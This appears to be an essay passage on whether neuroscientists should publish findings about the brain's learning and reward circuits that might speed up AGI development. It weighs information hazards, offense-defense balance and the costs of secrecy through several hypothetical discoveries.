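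The writer accepted that such work was probably safe because it avoided the central questions about intelligence, but suspected that it would fail for the same reason. A very capable mind could change its own goals as it learned, and researchers who avoid those questions may never understand how that happens, which they would need to know to give it lasting values. Byrnes replied that each generation hands the world to the next without first proving that its values will last. People try to raise children with good dispositions, and he thinks a good disposition might be enough for an AI. The writer answered that children already share human values because they are human, but the makers of a new kind of mind would have to work out how to give it values.

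I think this is the most serious objection to Byrnes's programme. A connectome could not settle it, because the circuits behind human kindness evolved in brains that could not rewrite themselves.

The two also valued time differently. As a rough illustration, the writer suggested that shortening a 30-year pause in AI by two years would not be worth a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of solving alignment within ten years. That is right if each year of the pause adds more than 0.05 points to the chance of a good outcome. But if the project has only a 1% chance of shortening the pause by two years, the expected loss is 0.02 years, and each year would have to add more than 5 points for the project to do more harm than good. Byrnes thinks the chance of speeding up AGI is low enough to make his preferred project well worth the risk.

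Byrnes also doubts that a long pause will happen. The writer hoped that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, even though nobody can stop people from thinking about it. Byrnes replied that researchers looking for more powerful kinds of AI often sincerely describe their work as safety research, so campaigns against today's AI companies might help those researchers. He puts the chance that AGI is more than 20 years away at somewhat below 50%. A basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040 or 2050, and scientists could need years more to interpret it, so he wants the work to start now. The two agreed not to pursue the question further.

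## How researchers decide what to publish

The disagreement between Byrnes and the 2026 post was partly about what scientists should make public. The underlying problem is usually called an information hazard, a term Bostrom (2011) introduced in *Information Hazards*. It means a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be data that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea whose details a capable team could work out, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to facts that are already published can also make them more dangerous, because it can save an attacker from searching through countless possibilities to find one that works.

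Publicity matters a good deal for theories of the cortex because dozens have already been published. Byrnes suspects that somebody has already proposed whatever idea AI developers are missing, and that it hasn't caught on because it seems implausible or nobody has made it work. If an unknown blogger identifies the right theory, hardly anyone will listen, but a famous researcher could do much more harm by identifying it in a conference lecture or releasing working code.

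Bostrom lists neuroscience among the fields that people building AI could draw on. But he thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because knowledge brings large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. He notes that scholars tend to favour their own field, so outsiders might need to help decide which research to promote. He leaves open whether society should become more cautious or keep a firm commitment to free inquiry, which could weaken if people made exceptions whenever it was convenient.

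### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them. In computer security, the defenders often gain more. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker, who can often fix it within weeks, and users' computers install the fix automatically. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have had the opposite effect, because a centrifuge design helps people build nuclear weapons but doesn't help anyone build better shelters against them. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

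A discovery about how the cortex learns is more like a centrifuge design than a software flaw, because no patch could protect society from a new kind of AI. But safety researchers could use the discovery to predict how such an AI would behave, whereas a centrifuge design is almost useless for defence.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse. A company that built a ruthless machine by mistake would not be an attacker in their sense, but they suggest that similar reasoning applies to careless users. In that case, the main remedy is to fix the technology itself, before publication if possible. For AGI, that would mean solving alignment first.

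A neuroscientist deciding whether to publish a result could ask who could use it, whether those people would get it soon anyway, whether the safety benefits depend on releasing it, and whether she could hold back part of it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who could apply its findings but couldn't discover them. Most AI companies are in this position with brain research, because they employ many engineers but few people who can record from living neurons. The form of the release also matters. A student with one graphics card might get a lot of use out of a working program but none out of a page of equations.

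The second question is easy to abuse. Scientists often say that publishing does little harm because another laboratory would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, since every laboratory could make it and then all of them would publish. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers should still consider whether AI companies would discover the result themselves. Their advice is good for a journal or a funder, which can set a rule for many people at once. It is harder on a lone scientist, who may lose the credit for a discovery to a rival who publishes it soon afterward.

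*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by Bostrom, is relevant to the other two questions because it separately considers openness about safety methods, scientific ideas, code, abilities and goals. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good unless it reveals too much other information. Openness about science and code could narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer needs six months to test a safeguard after the rest of its AI is finished. It could run the test and keep its lead if it were a year ahead of its rivals, but not if it were only a month ahead. Bostrom adds that openness does less harm if advanced AI is a long way off, since the information would have spread by then anyway. That argument for openness is weaker now than it was in 2017, because many people now expect AGI within ten years.

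Holding back part of a result works only if the missing part is hard to reproduce. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students built and released their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile.

### Byrnes's rule

Safety researchers sometimes ask Byrnes how he thinks AGI will work. In a conversation he recounts in one of his posts, he refuses to answer because his opinions are either wrong or dangerous. The other person protests that they work on safety too and an answer would help them.

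In *Endgame safety for AGI*, Byrnes argues that alignment researchers' need for an idea is no reason to publish it early if building AGI also requires it. Suppose he knows a secret, X, that would let a colleague work out a useful alignment idea, Y. If X is also needed to build AGI, somebody will discover it before AGI exists, and the colleague can work out Y then. In the meantime, there are plenty of other safety problems to work on. Withholding X also does little harm if Byrnes is wrong about it, since nobody will have wasted time on his mistake.

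Suppose Byrnes could publish X in 2027, someone else would otherwise publish it in 2033, and developers need ten years from publication to build AGI. AGI would then arrive in 2037 if he publishes and in 2043 if he waits. Safety researchers would have ten years to work with X in both cases, but waiting would give them six more years for work that doesn't depend on X. Scientists usually excuse publishing by saying that others will publish anyway, but Byrnes treats this as a reason to wait.

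The calculation changes if AGI also requires a second discovery that nobody will make until 2045. Publishing X in 2027 would then give safety researchers 18 years with it instead of 12, without bringing AGI any closer. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues more generally that whether research helps or harms depends on how it fits with the other discoveries that lead to superintelligence. But a scientist who has just found X can seldom tell which other discoveries are still missing.

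Byrnes's own forecasts also give a reason to question the rule. He expects superintelligence within about two years after a program based on the missing idea does something impressive. If Y takes five years to work out, safety researchers who wait for X to appear may run out of time. He agrees that people who leave safety work until the end will be worse off in some ways, but he doesn't think publishing X earlier would give them more time in that final period.

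Readers of the post raised other difficulties. One pointed out that if machine learning had stopped advancing in 2007, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn, but strongly agreed with Byrnes and thought the field was very far from that point. Another suggested that waiting could let less careful companies take a larger role in AI. If three companies have the best models and one of them concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. If five less careful companies catch up during a two-year wait, the share falls to an eighth. Someone at a company might also discover X and never publish it. Byrnes would be happy with that, because the company's safety team could use X while its competitors remained ignorant of it, but this helps only if the company has such a team and listens to it.

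### Why reward functions are different

Byrnes exempts most work on reward functions from his rule. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program. It becomes superb at winning if programmers reward it for winning, and equally superb at losing if they change a sign so that losing earns the reward. The learning method is the same in both cases, so developers can invent a powerful method without knowing what they should reward.

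By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on this kind of learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He therefore thinks safety researchers have to look for good reward functions deliberately and publish what they find. He makes an exception for drives such as curiosity, which are part of the reward function but would probably also make an AI more capable.

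### How high the price should be

The 2026 post is stricter. It accepts most neuroscience but argues that some of it erodes the protection people now get from not knowing the brain's algorithms. It says scientists should feel guilty about working on those algorithms and afraid to discuss them.

Byrnes objected that nobody could publish anything about alignment if even the faintest chance of speeding up AI were unacceptable. His example was a 2016 paper on logical induction that the writer had co-authored. The paper describes how an ideal reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and alignment researchers have treated this theoretical work as one of their field's achievements. Byrnes said it clearly failed the writer's standard. The writer agreed, and said that in hindsight the paper probably should not have been published,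 though the writer had not thought so at the time.

The answer was consistent, but neither of them named any AI system that the paper had made more capable. If it was a mistake to publish abstract mathematics with no known harmful use, the stricter standard would also keep much of theoretical neuroscience private.

Byrnes thinks researchers should give side effects a lot of weight, but not so much that no benefit could outweigh them. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* similarly advises people to compare how much a piece of work speeds up AI with how much it improves the chance of alignment, instead of simply labelling it safe or dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist requires at least ten times as much benefit as harm. She would publish a finding that raised the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point through better safety and lowered it by 0.05 points through lost time.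 If the loss were 0.2 points, she would keep the finding private. If she accepted no harm at all, she would keep it private in both cases.

The quality of her decision depends on her estimates, which the writer doubts people can make. Byrnes compares this distrust to ignoring every prophecy of doom because earlier ones were false. The writer thinks that ignoring such prophecies is fairly reasonable, and that the next prophet must make an unusually good case. So both start out suspicious, but Byrnes is more willing to let a good argument change his mind about a particular project.

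### What scientists and companies do now

Few neuroscientists apply tests like these. Connectomics is unusually open, and anyone can download the FlyWire and MICrONS data. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the scientists it funds to plan how they will share their data. If one of them wanted to keep a brain map private because of what AI developers might do with it, she would have to justify that to the agency.

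Researchers sometimes withhold part of a result. Huth's team withheld only its data on how people resist mind-reading. Among private organisations that build AI from brain research, Astera has promised to release nearly everything, while Flourish has announced no comparable policy. Neither seems to have based its choice on a public analysis of who else could use the findings.

Neuroscientists have paid more attention to what governments might do. In 2018, the Human Brain Project's ethics group published an opinion on dual use. The project's European funding was for civilian research only, but the group thought that simply dividing work into civilian and military missed many possible abuses. It asked researchers to consider political, security and intelligence uses as well as military ones, and argued that whole research systems share responsibility with individual scientists. The opinion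 is mainly about people misusing neuroscience, so it offers little help to someone deciding whether to publish a learning method.

In 2012, the neuroscientist Curtis Bell promoted a pledge in which scientists promise to learn how others might use neuroscience to violate human rights or international law, and to refuse to knowingly take part. A scientist could keep that promise and still publish a discovery that someone else later used to build a dangerous AI.

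Government rules on dual-use research mostly concern germs and toxins. A US policy issued in 2024 requires institutions to review work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins if it might, for example, make them more harmful. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, but his order also concerned this kind of biological research. A neuroscientist who works with botulinum toxin, which stops nerves from activating muscles, may need a review, but one who discovers how the cortex learns does not. Byrnes doubts that governments could do much about such discoveries, and notes that US restrictions on exporting an algorithm failed in practice and in court.

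Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published five voluntary principles for research on artificial consciousness in 2025. The principles would allow people to develop conscious AI only if doing so helped to prevent suffering or to understand the risks and benefits, and only with safeguards and in gradual steps. Organisations should also avoid overconfident claims under the principles, and share what they learn except where this would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm. Astera's promise to publish as it goes could conflict with that exception if its scientists ever found out how to create consciousness.

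### A rule for how the cortex learns

Hypothetical findings show how the four questions work in practice. Suppose a team discovers a one-page rule for how connections change in a mouse's cortex, and a small program based on the rule learns simple tasks from a hundredth of the usual number of examples.

Any AI company could test this within days. Byrnes thinks the cortex is easier to reverse-engineer than the hypothalamus and brainstem, so others would probably find the rule eventually. Safety researchers might learn something from it, but by Byrnes's standard they can wait for it. Withholding the program while publishing the biology would achieve little, because a competent engineer could turn one page of equations back into a program.

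Some people would publish anyway. According to Asterisk, AI researchers have largely mastered learning rules but have underexplored the signals that should drive learning. If so, one more rule would add little. Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already worked out many of the cortex's secrets, has proposed calling a finding hazardous only if it is new to the field, advances AI more than a typical conference paper, has no special value for safety, and is backed by strong evidence that it works in real AI systems at scale.

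Byrnes considers this a poor general test. He imagines a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets there would lag far behind the aircraft, and for quite a while they would not work at all because nobody would have invented rocket fuel. A piece of the brain's method might likewise do nothing impressive until researchers have the other pieces. He believes the most hazardous AI work is by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do very little. A test based on performance would miss their work until it was too late to withhold it. But without such a test, people could call almost any paper on the cortex dangerous, and nobody could prove them wrong.

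In this example, the program's early success gives the team more reason than usual to wait. They could spend a few months checking whether the advantage holds in larger systems, without telling anyone outside the laboratory how the rule works. The result would matter to both Millidge and Byrnes.

### A circuit for compassion

Suppose a team finds a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes a mouse distressed when a cage-mate is in pain and rewards it for helping. The team also works out how the circuit computes the reward.

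AI companies do not need this circuit to build a powerful machine, so publishing it would do little to change when AGI arrives. Other researchers are unlikely to find it soon, because nobody has yet mapped the full reward circuitry of even one species of mammal, as Marblestone and Payne point out. The safety benefit also depends on publishing, because nobody knows which company will build AGI first, and a design for a kinder machine is useless if that company has never seen it. Byrnes would publish the circuit, but if explaining it also revealed an efficient learning method, he would leave out that part and publish as much of the rest as he could.

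The opposing worries mostly concern what happens if the discovery only partly works. A company might install an artificial version of the circuit, announce that its AI was compassionate and stop looking for other problems. Publishing a partial solution could then be worse than publishing nothing. A machine that cared about people in a slightly wrong way might also treat them worse than an indifferent one would, for example by keeping them alive against their will. Byrnes has considered dangers of this sort and expects publication to reduce them overall. People who share the 2026 writer's doubts that copied drives would last in a self-modifying mind will expect publication to bring less benefit, but they won't expect it to speed up AI much either.

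Publishing the circuit also carries a risk unrelated to AI. A drug that strengthened the circuit might help some patients, while one that weakened it could appeal to an army that wanted its soldiers to hesitate less. The team could reduce this risk by publishing how the circuit computes its reward but leaving out the receptors that a drug could target. The omission would not affect AI developers, but doctors would lose the most useful part of the paper.

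### A complete mouse connectome

The third invented finding is a complete map of a mouse's brain. Neuroscientists, drug companies and AI developers could all use it. Making one would cost $100 million even by an optimistic estimate, so most of them could not make their own. Withholding the map would therefore be much more effective than withholding an equation.

A project could also release a mouse connectome in parts. It might publish the maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem immediately and keep the map of the cortex on its own computers, where approved scientists could analyze it without taking a copy. Geneticists already restrict access to some human DNA data, though they do so to protect donors' privacy. These restrictions work best when the users are few and easy to check, but thousands of laboratories might want a mouse connectome, and some would have partners in the AI industry.

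The value of this protection depends on what a map of the cortex would reveal. Someone who agrees with Byrnes would see little reason to restrict the map, because the connections mostly reflect what one mouse has learned. The 2026 writer would expect even a restricted map to help people build partial emulations. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* also counts helping emulation keep pace with brain-like AGI as a benefit. Only complete connectomes would provide that help, so a project that withheld the cortex, or never mapped it, would give up some of the benefit.

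For a project this large, the decision to publish is effectively made years earlier, when someone agrees to pay for it. Congress would be unlikely to spend $150 million on five brain maps and then keep them secret. Bostrom notes that people can respond to an information hazard without censorship, by investing less in discovering the information. A funder that feared a mouse connectome could refuse the grant or pay for something else far more easily than it could control the finished map.

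### What withholding costs

Shevlane and Dafoe leave medical and economic benefits out of their framework, but warn that these can outweigh an increase in misuse. The rule for how the cortex learns might help doctors retrain patients after a stroke. About 12 million people have a stroke each year, so a five-year delay would affect roughly 60 million. If the therapy would have helped one patient in a hundred, 600,000 people would go without that help. They are easier to forget than the victims of a future AI because nobody would know which patients the therapy would have helped. The harm from AI could be far larger, but a scientist who withholds the rule has to think that harm likely enough to justify the delay.

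Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Mineault could look at the code for the fly playing Beat Saber, so he was able to show that it made little use of what it saw. Nobody outside Eon could check the link between its fly brain and its virtual body in the same way while the company kept that part private. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about ability, since a weak program soon fails at its task but an unsafe one may behave well for years. Outsiders are therefore especially useful for checking safety. A scientist who believes she has found the brain's learning method may be wrong, and a few trusted friends are less likely to find the error than the many readers of a published paper.

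Careful researchers who withhold their work may also let others get ahead. A secretive company can read every paper that academics publish without publishing its own. If the academics stop publishing too, the company loses a source of ideas, but its own discoveries give it a larger advantage. Critics of strict secrecy in alignment research add that capabilities researchers share ideas freely and improve them quickly, while safety researchers who share only with a small circle fall further behind. Eckersley and Sandberg favoured openness about emulation partly because it would make a monopoly less likely. But openness would also leave a careful leader less time to install safeguards, so it helps more if the greater danger is one group taking power than if it is an AI that nobody can control.

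Withholding research can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles about nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. If a well-known theorist of the cortex suddenly stopped publishing, AI companies might draw a similar conclusion and offer her a job.
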